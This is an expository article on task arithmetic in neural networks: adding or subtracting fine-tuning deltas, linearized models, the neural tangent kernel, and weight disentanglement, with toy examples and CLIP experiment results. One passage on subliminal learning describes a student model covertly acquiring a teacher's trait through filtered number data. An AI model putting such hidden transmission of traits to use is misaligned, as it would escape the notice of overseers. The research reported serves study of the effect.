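# Linear approximations of fine-tuning: why weight changes add, and why distillation pulls a student toward its teacher

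## Fine-tuning deltas, linearized networks and distillation

A neural network computes its outputs from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, usually in stages. A developer first trains the network on a very large and general body of data (pretraining), then trains it further on a smaller body of data for a narrower purpose, such as reading traffic signs (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning begins from the pretrained weights and ends at somewhat different ones. The difference, weight by weight, is the delta:

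τ = θ* − θ₀

Here θ₀ is the network's weights before fine-tuning and θ* is its weights after. Researchers who merge models usually call the difference, θ* − θ₀, a task vector. It has one entry for each weight, which means billions of entries for a large language model.

A developer can add the deltas of several tasks to one network, or subtract one, and the network gains or loses the corresponding abilities. When a student network learns to copy the outputs of a fine-tuned teacher, its weights tend to move in the direction of the teacher's delta if both networks started from the same weights. A common explanation for both effects treats the network as a linear function of its weights near θ₀.

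### Adding and subtracting deltas

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the first demonstration that arithmetic on deltas works. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, write the general operation as

θ = θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ

where τₜ is the delta of task t and the coefficient αₜ says how far to go along it. With a single task and α = 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned network. A negative coefficient moves the weights away from the fine-tuned network, on the far side of the starting point.

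To test addition, Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP models, image classifiers that match pictures to written labels and so need no new output layer for a new task. They fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model on eight tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs, and added the resulting deltas back to the pretrained weights. They divided the accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned on that task alone, so 100 percent means no loss compared with that copy. Networks built from two deltas kept 98.9 percent on average, and the best network built from all eight kept 91.2 percent, with no training beyond the eight separate runs. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated the standard recipe on several CLIP models and T5 text models and reported between about 77 and 91 percent. Addition therefore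 works well but loses some accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on the model.

Subtracting a task's delta makes a network forget that task. In the largest CLIP model of the study, subtraction cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. Two comparisons show that the direction of the delta matters. Using a random vector of the same size in each layer instead left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9 percent. Training the network to do badly on the target task erased the ability but also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3 percent.

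The same method worked on text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. When they subtracted that delta from the original model, the share fell to 0.8 percent, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. They also combined addition and subtraction to build a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data. They took the delta of a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews, added the delta from training a model to predict Yelp text, and subtracted the delta from training it to predict Amazon text. For the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy from 88.6 to 89.9 percent, compared with 91.1 percent for a model fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews.

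The coefficients in all these experiments came from a search on held-out data, which improves the reported figures somewhat but cannot explain why any coefficient works at all. A network's layers multiply the outputs of earlier layers by their weights and apply non-linear functions, so changing one weight alters the effect of changing many others. Two deltas that are each useful alone could easily produce nonsense when added together.

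### The linearized network

Very close to its starting point, a smooth function looks like a straight line, and the same holds for a network viewed as a function of its weights. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with weights θ, and δ for a change in the weights. The first-order Taylor expansion is

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · δ

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives, for every weight, how fast the output on x changes as that weight changes. The right-hand side is the linearized model, and the set of functions it can express is the tangent space. The linearized model is linear only in the weights and can be as complicated a function of the input as the network itself, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) also stress in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

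Stacking these gradients for a set of inputs gives the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output on each input and one column for each weight. For example, the model f(x) = a·b·x has two weights, which start at a = 2 and b = 3. On the input x = 1, the output is 6. A small increase in a raises this output by three times that amount, because b is 3, and a small increase in b raises it by twice that amount, because a is 2. The row of the Jacobian for x = 1 is therefore (3, 2), and the row for x = 2 is (6, 4).

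Now suppose one task's delta raises a by 0.1 and another's raises b by 0.1. On x = 1, the first delta alone gives 6.3 and the second alone gives 6.2, so the linearized model predicts 6.5 for the two together. The true value is 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. With deltas ten times as large, the prediction is 11 and the true value is 12. The error is a hundred times larger because it comes from the product of the two changes, which the Taylor expansion drops. Deltas are therefore only sure to add almost exactly when they are small.

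The same gradients show how training on one input affects another. Suppose that a training step uses the input x′. Gradient descent changes the weights by δ = −η·χ·∇f(x′; θ₀), where η is the learning rate and χ is the derivative of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to the output. Putting this δ into the Taylor expansion gives the change in the output on any other input x:

f(x; θ₀ + δ) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ −η·χ·k(x, x′), where k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

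*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the function k, the neural tangent kernel or NTK. It is the inner product of the two gradients, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. In the small model k(1, 1) = 3·3 + 2·2 = 13 and k(1, 2) = 3·6 + 2·4 = 26, so a step that raises the output on x = 1 raises the output on x = 2 by twice as much. When the inner product is zero, training on one input does not change the output on the other, to first order. This cannot happen for two non-zero inputs in the small model, because its gradients all lie along one line, but it can in a network with millions of weights, where gradients can point in many independent directions.

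### When the approximation survives training

A Taylor expansion is accurate for a small enough step, but training takes many steps, and the Jacobian changes as the weights move. In the small model, moving a and b from 2 and 3 to 3 and 4 changes the Jacobian's row for x = 1 from (3, 2) to (4, 3). Training is in the linear regime if the linearized model stays accurate from start to finish. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this lazy training.

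Theory guarantees the linear regime for very wide networks, which have many units in each layer. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the width goes to infinity, the NTK stops changing during training. Roughly, this is because so many weights contribute to each output in a wide layer that each has to move only a little to fit the data, and such small changes barely affect the gradients. Lee and colleagues measured how much the weights change by training networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits. As the width n grew, the relative change in the weights shrank in proportion to 1/√n in the first and last layers and 1/n in the middle layers. They also proved that, below a certain learning rate, a wide enough network stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearized counterpart throughout training.

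Width is only one route to the linear regime. For a squared-error loss, Chizat and colleagues showed that a network stays close to its linearization if the following quantity is small:

(distance from the initial outputs to the targets) × (curvature) ÷ (slope)²

The slope is the size of the Jacobian at the start, and the curvature is the size of the second derivatives, which measure how fast the Jacobian changes. The first factor suggests why fine-tuning might stay in the linear regime even at ordinary widths. A pretrained network often does passably on the new task already, so its outputs and weights don't need to change much. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for fine-tuning with a prompt that recasts the task as filling in a missing word, as the network learned to do in pretraining. If a sufficiently wide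 pretrained network nearly solves the recast task before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning it stays in the linear regime.

Real networks have finite width, and many studies simply assumed that the result carries over. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) criticize several earlier uses of the linearized model for this assumption. They add a penalty to the loss on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Their upper bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. They use this to derive a limit on the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linearization. However, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include this penalty, and a strong penalty can hinder the network from learning the new task.

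Malladi and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a fairly small model that predicts masked words, using 16 or 64 examples per label. They counted a task as linear if the NTK could solve it nearly as well as fine-tuning did, if the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and if the kernel changed little. Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently. However, they chose the thresholds by hand, and recovering half of the improvement is a generous standard for accuracy. It is therefore reasonable to expect fine-tuning to stay in the linear regime, but this has to be checked for each model and task. Training can also work better outside that regime. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image networks did worse when forced into the lazy regime, where training is approximately linear.

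### Teachers, students and subliminal learning

Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers commonly use it to pass useful behaviour from a capable model to a smaller one. The developer runs the teacher on a set of inputs, here called the public inputs, and adjusts the student's weights until its outputs match the teacher's. In the simplest version, the loss is the squared difference between the two outputs, summed over the public inputs. For language models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) distinguishes two forms. With soft labels, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). With hard labels, it learns only from text the teacher generated, which carries much less information per token.

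The arguments about deltas cover the special case in which teacher and student have a shared start, meaning that both begin from the same weights θ₀. Fine-tuning moves the teacher to θ₀ + τ, and the student is then trained from θ₀ to imitate it. Two copies of one pretrained model have a shared start, but two models pretrained from the same random weights with the data in a different order do not, because their weights diverge during pretraining.

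In subliminal learning, a student acquires more than its training data appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues described the effect, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction, and asked it for its favourite animal. When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers that named it rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent in the best run with the model's default system prompt. This teacher had no delta, because the instruction did not change its weights. Tang and colleagues gave their teacher a delta by fine-tuning the preference into it, and the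 student still acquired the preference. The two groups disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves, whereas Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the weights of a small model.

The linearized model partly explains why deltas add, because if the output is linear in the weights, two deltas together change it by the sum of their separate changes. But this holds on every input, so a delta for traffic signs that also disturbed the outputs on handwritten digits would spoil the merged network even in a linear model. Merging therefore also requires weight disentanglement, which means that each delta affects only its own task. In distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs only on the public inputs, which may have nothing to do with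 what the teacher learned. Many changes to the student's weights would reproduce those outputs equally well, so matching them does not by itself explain why gradient descent should move the student along the teacher's delta.

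## What it means for deltas to add without interference

A developer who adds a traffic-sign delta and a handwritten-digit delta to the same network wants it to read signs as well as the network fine-tuned only on signs, and digits as well as the network fine-tuned only on digits. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues express this as an equation, which they call the task arithmetic property. Each task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ, such as photographs of traffic signs, and no input belongs to more than one task. A network has the property around θ₀, for a given set of deltas, if the following holds for all coefficients in some range:

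f(x; θ₀ + Σₛ αₛτₛ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + Σₛ αₛτₛ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside all the tasks

On a photograph of a sign, the merged network must give exactly the output it would give with the sign delta alone. On a photograph of a dog, which belongs to neither task, it must give the pretrained network's output. The coefficients can be negative, so the equations also cover subtraction. Subtracting the digit delta is allowed to change the network's outputs only on digits.

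Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mastering Task Arithmetic* that this property does not cover task analogies, such as the Yelp sentiment classifier that Ilharco and colleagues built from Amazon reviews. That method worked only because a delta trained on Amazon reviews also changed the outputs on Yelp reviews. If the network had satisfied the equations above, with Amazon and Yelp reviews as separate tasks, the Amazon delta would not have changed those outputs.

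### Weight disentanglement and how to measure it

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call a network weight disentangled, with respect to a set of deltas, if its output splits into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σₜ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ)

Here gₜ is zero on every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero on the inputs of every task. When the input is a sign, only the sign part contributes to the output, and only the sign delta affects that part. The network then behaves like several separate functions, each with its own inputs and its own coefficient. Each part can depend on its delta in any way, so the definition does not require the network to be linear in its weights.

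The definition also doesn't require correct answers. If fine-tuning on signs goes badly, the network can read signs poorly and still be perfectly disentangled, as long as the sign delta has no effect on digits.

To measure how far a real network departs from the definition, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two deltas and compute the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ₌₁,₂ E[ dist( f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ]

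E averages over the inputs of task t, and dist is any measure of the distance between two outputs. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two networks predict different labels and 0 if they predict the same one. Suppose adding the sign delta changes the predicted digit on 3 percent of digit images, and adding the digit delta changes the predicted sign on 5 percent of sign images. The error is then 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, out of a maximum of 2.

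For several pairs of tasks, they computed this error on a 20 × 20 grid of coefficients between −3 and 3, using 2,048 test images from each dataset. In the small CLIP model ViT-B/32, the error was low in a region around the pretrained weights and rose when both coefficients went above 1. This is consistent with merging experiments, where the best coefficient is usually below 1. Most developers use the same coefficient for every delta, so their merges lie on the diagonal of the grid. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports errors consistently close to zero along the diagonal in its experiments, which included a training method designed to reduce interference.

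The error stays at zero even when a delta makes the network much less confident about another task's images, as long as the most likely label does not change. The formula also averages only over the two tasks' inputs, so it does not measure whether the merged network still matches the pretrained one on other inputs.

### Effects that sum and effects that stay separate

Linearity and disentanglement are easy to confuse because both make merging sound safe. Linearity means that the effects of deltas add, while disentanglement means that each delta changes the network's output only on its own task's inputs. Two small models show that a network can have either property without the other.

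The first model is exactly linear and has two weights. Its gradient is (1, 0) on the only input of task 1 and (0.6, 0.8) on the only input of task 2. Each task requires the output on its input to rise by 1. Many deltas would achieve this, but gradient descent finds the shortest because it moves the weights only along the gradient of the input it trains on. Both gradients have length 1, so the shortest delta for each task equals its gradient.

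Each delta also changes the other task's output. The delta (1, 0) raises the output on task 2 by (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6, and the delta (0.6, 0.8) raises the output on task 1 by the same amount. Adding the deltas gives (1.6, 0.8), which raises both outputs by 1.6 instead of 1. The extra 0.6 is the inner product of the gradients for the two inputs, which is called the neural tangent kernel for those inputs.

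The second model is nonlinear, with output w₁² on task 1 and w₂² on task 2, and both weights start at 1. The delta (1, 0) raises w₁ to 2 and the output on task 1 from 1 to 4, a change of 3. The linearized model predicts a change of only 2, because the slope of w₁² at the starting point is 2. The output on task 2 stays the same because it does not depend on w₁. Likewise, the delta (0, 1) raises the output on task 2 from 1 to 4 and leaves the output on task 1 unchanged.

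| Change in output | Task 1's delta | Task 2's delta | Both deltas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, task 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Linear model, task 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Squared model, task 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Squared model, task 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The effects of the two deltas add in every row, but the deltas still interfere in the linear model. The squared model is perfectly disentangled, even though its linearization is off by a third. Doubling a delta in the squared model changes the output by 8 instead of 6, so a developer could not predict the result by extrapolation, but the other task would be unaffected.

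A measure of interference can therefore test for either of two things. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) compares the merged model's outputs with a prediction that adds the two deltas' separate effects, including any non-linearity along each delta. This comparison would show no interference in any row of the table, because all the rows sum. The disentanglement error would count the linear model's extra 0.6 as interference if it were large enough to change a label.

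*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* applied this measure to deltas for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, rescaled to equal length. On coding prompts, a coding delta interfered with a safety delta about six points more than with a mathematics delta. The difference was larger on instruction prompts and disappeared on mathematics prompts. Interference therefore depends on both the pair of deltas and the prompts, so a test with only one kind of prompt can miss it.

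The linear model also shows that good performance does not require disentanglement. If a developer multiplies both deltas by 0.625, the merged network raises each output by 0.625 × 1.6 = 1, as required. The task arithmetic property still fails, because either delta alone, scaled by 0.625, would raise its own output by only 0.625. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement the only necessary condition for task arithmetic, which is true of the property they defined but not of high accuracy after a search for the best coefficient. Related tasks can help each other, and the disentanglement error counts this help as interference. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2024) defends the focus on separation by arguing that task arithmetic mainly concerns tasks that compete.

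### The condition on gradients

For a linearized network, the definition of disentanglement reduces to a simple condition. On an input x from task 1, the output with both deltas is

f(x; θ₀) + α₁τ₁ · ∇f(x; θ₀) + α₂τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

This equals the output with the first delta alone only if the last term is zero. The delta of task 2 must therefore be orthogonal to the gradient at every input in task 1, and the delta of task 1 to the gradient at every input in task 2. Yoshida and colleagues derive this condition and conclude that linearizing a network is not enough to prevent interference. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* calls the resemblance between the linearized sum and weight disentanglement "superficial" unless the condition holds.

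Real deltas meet the condition only approximately, so the size of the violation matters. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) proves that the condition is sufficient for any number of tasks and measures the violation as the average squared product of a delta and the gradients on another task's inputs. This average equals τᵀAτ, where τ is the delta and the matrix A depends only on the pretrained network and the other task's inputs. Doubling a delta therefore quadruples the violation, and two deltas of the same length can interfere by very different amounts if they point in different directions.

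Yoshida and colleagues computed nearly the same quantity for CLIP models fine-tuned in linearized form on eight image tasks. For ViT-B/32, the value was 4.1 for the pair of car models and handwritten digits, 6.6 for textures and traffic signs, and 10.1 for EuroSAT and RESISC45, two datasets of overhead images. The disentanglement error was more sensitive to the choice of coefficients when the value was higher. They then merged deltas for all 28 pairs of tasks and compared each pair's value with the accuracy the merged network kept. The correlations were −0.80 and −0.84 in the two smaller models and −0.61 in the largest. The plots include deltas trained with and without a penalty against interference, so part of the relationship may come from the difference between the two training methods.

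### Kernel eigenfunctions

The condition applies to deltas, but in a linearized network the kernel largely determines them. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients of the training inputs, so the final delta is a weighted sum of those gradients, with coefficient βᵥ for training input xᵥ. The delta therefore changes the output at any other input x by Σᵥ βᵥ k(xᵥ, x), where k is the kernel. In the linear model above, task 1 has a single training input with coefficient 1, so its effect on task 2 is the kernel value, 0.6.

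Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use this to study which kernels allow task arithmetic, and they answer in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions. For a finite list of inputs, the kernel is a matrix of its values for every pair of inputs, and an eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs over those inputs that the matrix only rescales. In the linear model, the rows of the matrix are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Its eigenfunctions are (1, 1), which the matrix multiplies by 1.6, and (1, −1), which it multiplies by 0.4. Every output change the linearized network can learn is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions.

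"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" proves that a kernel can perform task arithmetic if each task uses only localized eigenfunctions, meaning ones that are zero outside that task's inputs. On an input from task 1, every eigenfunction that task 2 uses is zero, so the whole change learned for task 2 is zero there too. The linear model's eigenfunctions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are not localized because each is non-zero on both tasks, and the model's shortest deltas interfere.

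However, localization is not always necessary, because eigenfunctions that are non-zero on another task's inputs can cancel there. In the linear model, the delta (1, −0.75) raises the output on task 1 by 1 and changes the output on task 2 by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This pattern of changes, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and the two halves cancel on task 2. The delta (0, 1.25) raises the output on task 2 by 1 and leaves task 1 unchanged, so the sum of the two deltas raises both outputs by exactly 1. But each delta has length 1.25 instead of 1, and gradient descent on one task would not find it, because training on one task provides no information about the other task's gradient.

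Cancellation is possible here because each task has only one input. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that localization becomes necessary if the eigenfunctions are linearly independent on each task's inputs, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero on all those inputs unless every coefficient is zero. For standard networks with random weights and inputs spread evenly around a ring, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, which extend all the way around the ring and are linearly independent on any arc. They conclude that these networks cannot perform task arithmetic in this setting.

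This conclusion is guaranteed only for tasks made of finitely many waves. An infinite series of waves can add up to a bump on one arc that is exactly zero on the rest of the ring, so a task with infinitely many non-zero weights could be an exception. Training on one arc alone would not normally produce such exact cancellation elsewhere, so interference is still likely in these networks, but the example does not prove task arithmetic impossible.

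To look for localization in a pretrained network, the same researchers used CLIP ViT-B/32, with the aerial photographs of RESISC45 as the trained task and Cars, a dataset of car models, as the control. They drew 200 random training images from each dataset, computed the kernel between the RESISC45 images and all 400 images, and estimated the eigenfunctions φ from the resulting matrix. For each image, they then computed the local energy:

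E(x) = Σᵨ φᵨ(x)²

The energy is the sum of the squared eigenfunctions, so positive and negative values can't cancel. If the eigenfunctions are localized, the energy should be high on RESISC45 images and close to zero on car images. It was significantly higher on the RESISC45 images, and other pairs of datasets gave similar results. The localization was much weaker in a network with random weights.

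Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic works because of these localized eigenfunctions, but their measurement supports a weaker claim. Their proof requires eigenfunctions that are exactly zero on the other task, and the experiment found only that they were smaller there. The local energy also gives every eigenfunction equal weight, including those the fine-tuned network hardly uses. Aerial photographs and pictures of cars are easy to separate, so EuroSAT and RESISC45, which had the highest value of the three pairs above, would be a harder test. The kernel at the pretrained weights describes only the linearized network, and ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP does not stay in the linear regime.

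### Does disentanglement explain task arithmetic?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement the crucial factor that makes task arithmetic effective, and say it is "trivial to see" that it is equivalent to the task arithmetic property. To derive the decomposition from the property, let gₜ be the network's output with delta t alone on the inputs of task t, and zero on all other inputs. Let g₀ be the pretrained output on inputs outside all the tasks, and zero elsewhere. These parts meet the definition of disentanglement. Conversely, if the decomposition holds, only gₜ is non-zero on the inputs of task t, so the other deltas cannot affect the output there.

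This makes the explanation look circular. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that weight disentanglement is a "phenomenological description" of the desired outcome and does not identify its cause. They are right about the definition. Saying that the sign delta does not affect digits doesn't explain why a merged network still classifies digits correctly, because it only restates the fact to be explained.

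Using the disentanglement error to explain accuracy has a similar problem. If two networks predict different labels on 5 percent of a task's images, their accuracies on that task can differ by at most 5 percentage points. So when the disentanglement error is low, adding the other delta can reduce accuracy only slightly at the same coefficients. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that linearized CLIP models kept more of their single-task accuracy after merging, and they attribute this to the models' lower disentanglement error. But the two measurements overlap so much that one can hardly count as the cause of the other.

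The definition is still useful because it corrects the explanation from linearity. The two small models show that linearity is neither sufficient nor necessary for deltas to add without interference. We need to explain why deltas have so little effect outside their own tasks.

The condition on gradients goes further than the definition, even though Liu and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to disentanglement between two tasks in a linearized network. Before merging anything, a researcher can compute each task's delta and the pretrained network's gradients and use them to predict whether the deltas will interfere, and the prediction could be wrong. The correlations that Yoshida and colleagues found are evidence of this kind, but they do not explain why a pretrained network's gradients would be nearly orthogonal to the deltas of other tasks.

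Favero, one of the researchers who introduced weight disentanglement, claims to provide a "mechanistic explanation" of task arithmetic in the doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025). The claim is based on the findings that disentanglement is absent in networks with random weights and that linearized fine-tuning strengthens it. These findings suggest that pretraining causes disentanglement, but the thesis says that how it does so is an unanswered question. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) likewise says that the roles of the pretraining data and the training algorithm are not yet understood. Liu and colleagues propose that pretrained networks use different internal features for different tasks.

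The fine-tuning method could also be part of the cause. Jin and colleagues define disentanglement as a property of a set of deltas, not of the network, because the practical aim is to find better deltas for an existing network. They apply the definition only to the part of the network that turns an input into an internal representation, because the part that turns this representation into labels is separate for each task and stays fixed. The linear model supports treating disentanglement as a property of the deltas, since with the same starting weights and gradients, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) interfere, while (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) do not.

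## Whether task arithmetic depends on the linear regime

If fine-tuning stayed in the linear regime, the effects of several deltas on any output would add. Wortsman et al. and Ilharco et al., who did much of the early work on merging fine-tuned models, suggested that this is why task arithmetic works. Ortiz-Jimenez et al. tested the idea on CLIP models in 2023 and rejected it, but found that networks merge better when training forces them to be linear.

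We can test the hypothesis on a single task by applying the delta τ from ordinary fine-tuning to the linearized model, f_lin, instead of the network. This is called post-hoc linearization because the linearization comes after training. If training stayed in the linear regime, f_lin with τ applied should classify images about as well as the fine-tuned network does.

Even if the linear approximation failed on single tasks, linearity could still explain merging. The non-linear part of a delta's effect might help a network with only one delta but contribute nothing after merging. In that case, a linearized model with all the deltas added should do as well as the ordinary merged network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore compared merged models as well.

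### Eight image tasks, three ways of using a delta

They used the eight image tasks from Ilharco and colleagues and three CLIP models of increasing capability (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14). Besides ordinary fine-tuning and post-hoc linearization, they tried linearized fine-tuning, which trains f_lin itself to find the delta that best suits the linearized model. Every run used 2,000 steps with batches of 128 images and the same learning rate. They did not search for better settings, so linearized fine-tuning had no tuning advantage.

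For addition, they used one coefficient for all eight deltas and chose it separately for each method on held-out images. For subtraction, they looked for the lowest accuracy on the target task while keeping at least 95 percent of the pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracies in percent. Normalized accuracy is the merged model's accuracy relative to that of models of the same kind that contain only one delta.

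| Method | B/32: eight deltas added | B/32: normalized | B/32: one delta subtracted | L/14: eight deltas added | L/14: normalized | L/14: one delta subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 48.4 | – | 48.4 | 64.4 | – | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 |
| Post-hoc linearization | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 | 75.2 | 90.0 | 12.1 |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 7.9 |

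The prediction about single tasks failed at every model size. Dividing the merged accuracy by the normalized accuracy gives only a rough estimate of accuracy with one delta, because the normalized figure averages eight separate ratios. The estimate for ViT-B/32 is about 93 percent for the fine-tuned network and about 70 percent for its post-hoc linearization, and for ViT-L/14 it is about 96 and 84 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning of these models therefore relies heavily on effects that the Taylor expansion leaves out.

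The fallback explanation also failed. With the same eight deltas added, the ordinary ViT-B/32 network reached 71.4 percent and the linearized model only 57.1 percent. The ordinary network could keep this 14-point lead only if the deltas' non-linear effects also combined without destroying one another, which linearity cannot explain. Favero's 2025 thesis still presents this result under the heading that task arithmetic "is not a consequence of linear fine-tuning", as Favero and the other researchers had argued two years earlier.

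### Why linearized models interfere less

Linearized fine-tuning gave the best merged models at all three sizes. Its lead over ordinary fine-tuning was 5.1 points for ViT-B/32, 5.8 for ViT-B/16 and 3.4 for ViT-L/14. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say the advantage shrinks steadily as models grow. That is true of normalized accuracy, but in these figures the lead rises slightly before it falls.

A second-order expansion suggests why linearization might help. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. On an input from task 1, adding the delta of task 2 to a network that already has the delta of task 1 changes the output by approximately

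∇f · τ₂ + ½ τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

All three terms are interference. The second and third come from curvature, and the third grows with both deltas. A linearized model has no curvature, so only the first term remains. This removes two sources of interference but does not guarantee less interference overall, because the curvature terms could happen to cancel the first one in the original model.

The higher normalized accuracy of post-hoc linearization, 81.9 against 76.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, is weak evidence that it reduces interference. A delta that did nothing would give a normalized accuracy of 100 percent, and the post-hoc linearized model gains much less over the pretrained network than the fine-tuned network does, so merging has less improvement to remove. A fairer measure is the share of that improvement that survives merging. Using the rough single-task figures for ViT-B/32,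 the share is about 51 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, 41 percent for post-hoc linearization and 68 percent for linearized fine-tuning. On this measure, linearizing an ordinary delta afterwards brings no benefit, so the evidence for less interference has to come from elsewhere.

A linearized model with one delta reaches about 90 percent accuracy, close to the ordinary network's 93, so low initial accuracy cannot explain why it keeps more of that accuracy when deltas are added. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured the disentanglement error, which is how often another task's delta changes a predicted label. They mapped this error across the coefficients that scale the deltas. The region with low error was larger for linearized models than for ordinary ones, and training the linearized model directly did not shrink it.

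Subtracting a delta to make a model forget a task also works better in linearized models. With ViT-B/32, subtracting ordinary deltas left 24.0 percent accuracy on the forgotten task, while subtracting the same deltas in the linearized model left 14.8 percent. ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same (60.7 and 60.3 percent), so the extra forgetting did not come from general damage to the model. Fine-tuning the linearized model lowered accuracy on the forgotten task further, to 10.9 percent. With ViT-B/16, however, fine-tuning the linearized model did no better than linearizing after ordinary fine-tuning (11.3 against 10.8 percent), so the benefit there came from the linearized model itself and not from better deltas.

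Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the better forgetting to lower interference with the control task. Curvature may contribute in another way, because it makes subtracting a delta change the output by a different amount than adding it. In the squared model, adding a task's delta raises the output by 3, but subtracting it lowers the output by only 1. In the linearized version, the output rises or falls by 2. We can't tell from the accuracies whether curvature weakens subtraction in CLIP in the same way.

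### The same experiment without pretraining

Linearity could still be enough by itself for successful merging, even if there are other ways to achieve it. Testing this requires a network that is exactly linear but lacks the other properties of pretrained networks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built such networks by starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones and training on the same eight tasks.

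With ordinary training, ViT-B/32 reached an average of 48.5 percent on single tasks. Adding the eight deltas reduced accuracy to 5.5 percent, almost the same as the untrained network's 5.3 percent. Linearized training reached 27.8 percent on single tasks and 3.8 percent after addition. The effects of the deltas add exactly in the linearized model, by construction, yet the result was no better than guessing. The larger models failed in the same way.

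The weak performance of these networks before addition is unlikely to explain why they failed to merge, because the pretrained ViT-B/32 kept about half of its improvement after addition, while the randomly initialized one kept almost none. The disentanglement error was also high for every pair of tasks that the researchers plotted. So a network can merge well without linear fine-tuning, as the pretrained CLIP models did, and an exactly linear network can fail to merge at all.

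The difference must come from pretraining, which leaves the weights in a state where training on one task disturbs other tasks relatively little. The control cannot show which aspect of pretraining matters, because it removes the data, the training objective and the long training run together. CLIP's particular training is not essential, since merging deltas also worked, though less well, for a ViT-B/16 pretrained only to classify ImageNet photographs. For that model, linearized fine-tuning kept a larger share of single-task accuracy after merging than standard fine-tuning did, but it still produced a worse merged model because its single-task accuracy was too low.

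### How linearized fine-tuning works and what it costs

Evaluating f_lin during training requires only the product of the Jacobian with one vector, the current delta, so there is no need to store the full Jacobian, which would be far too large. Software can compute this Jacobian-vector product during the same pass through the network that computes the output. For each intermediate result, it keeps the value at θ₀ and how much that value would change, to first order, if the weights moved by the delta.

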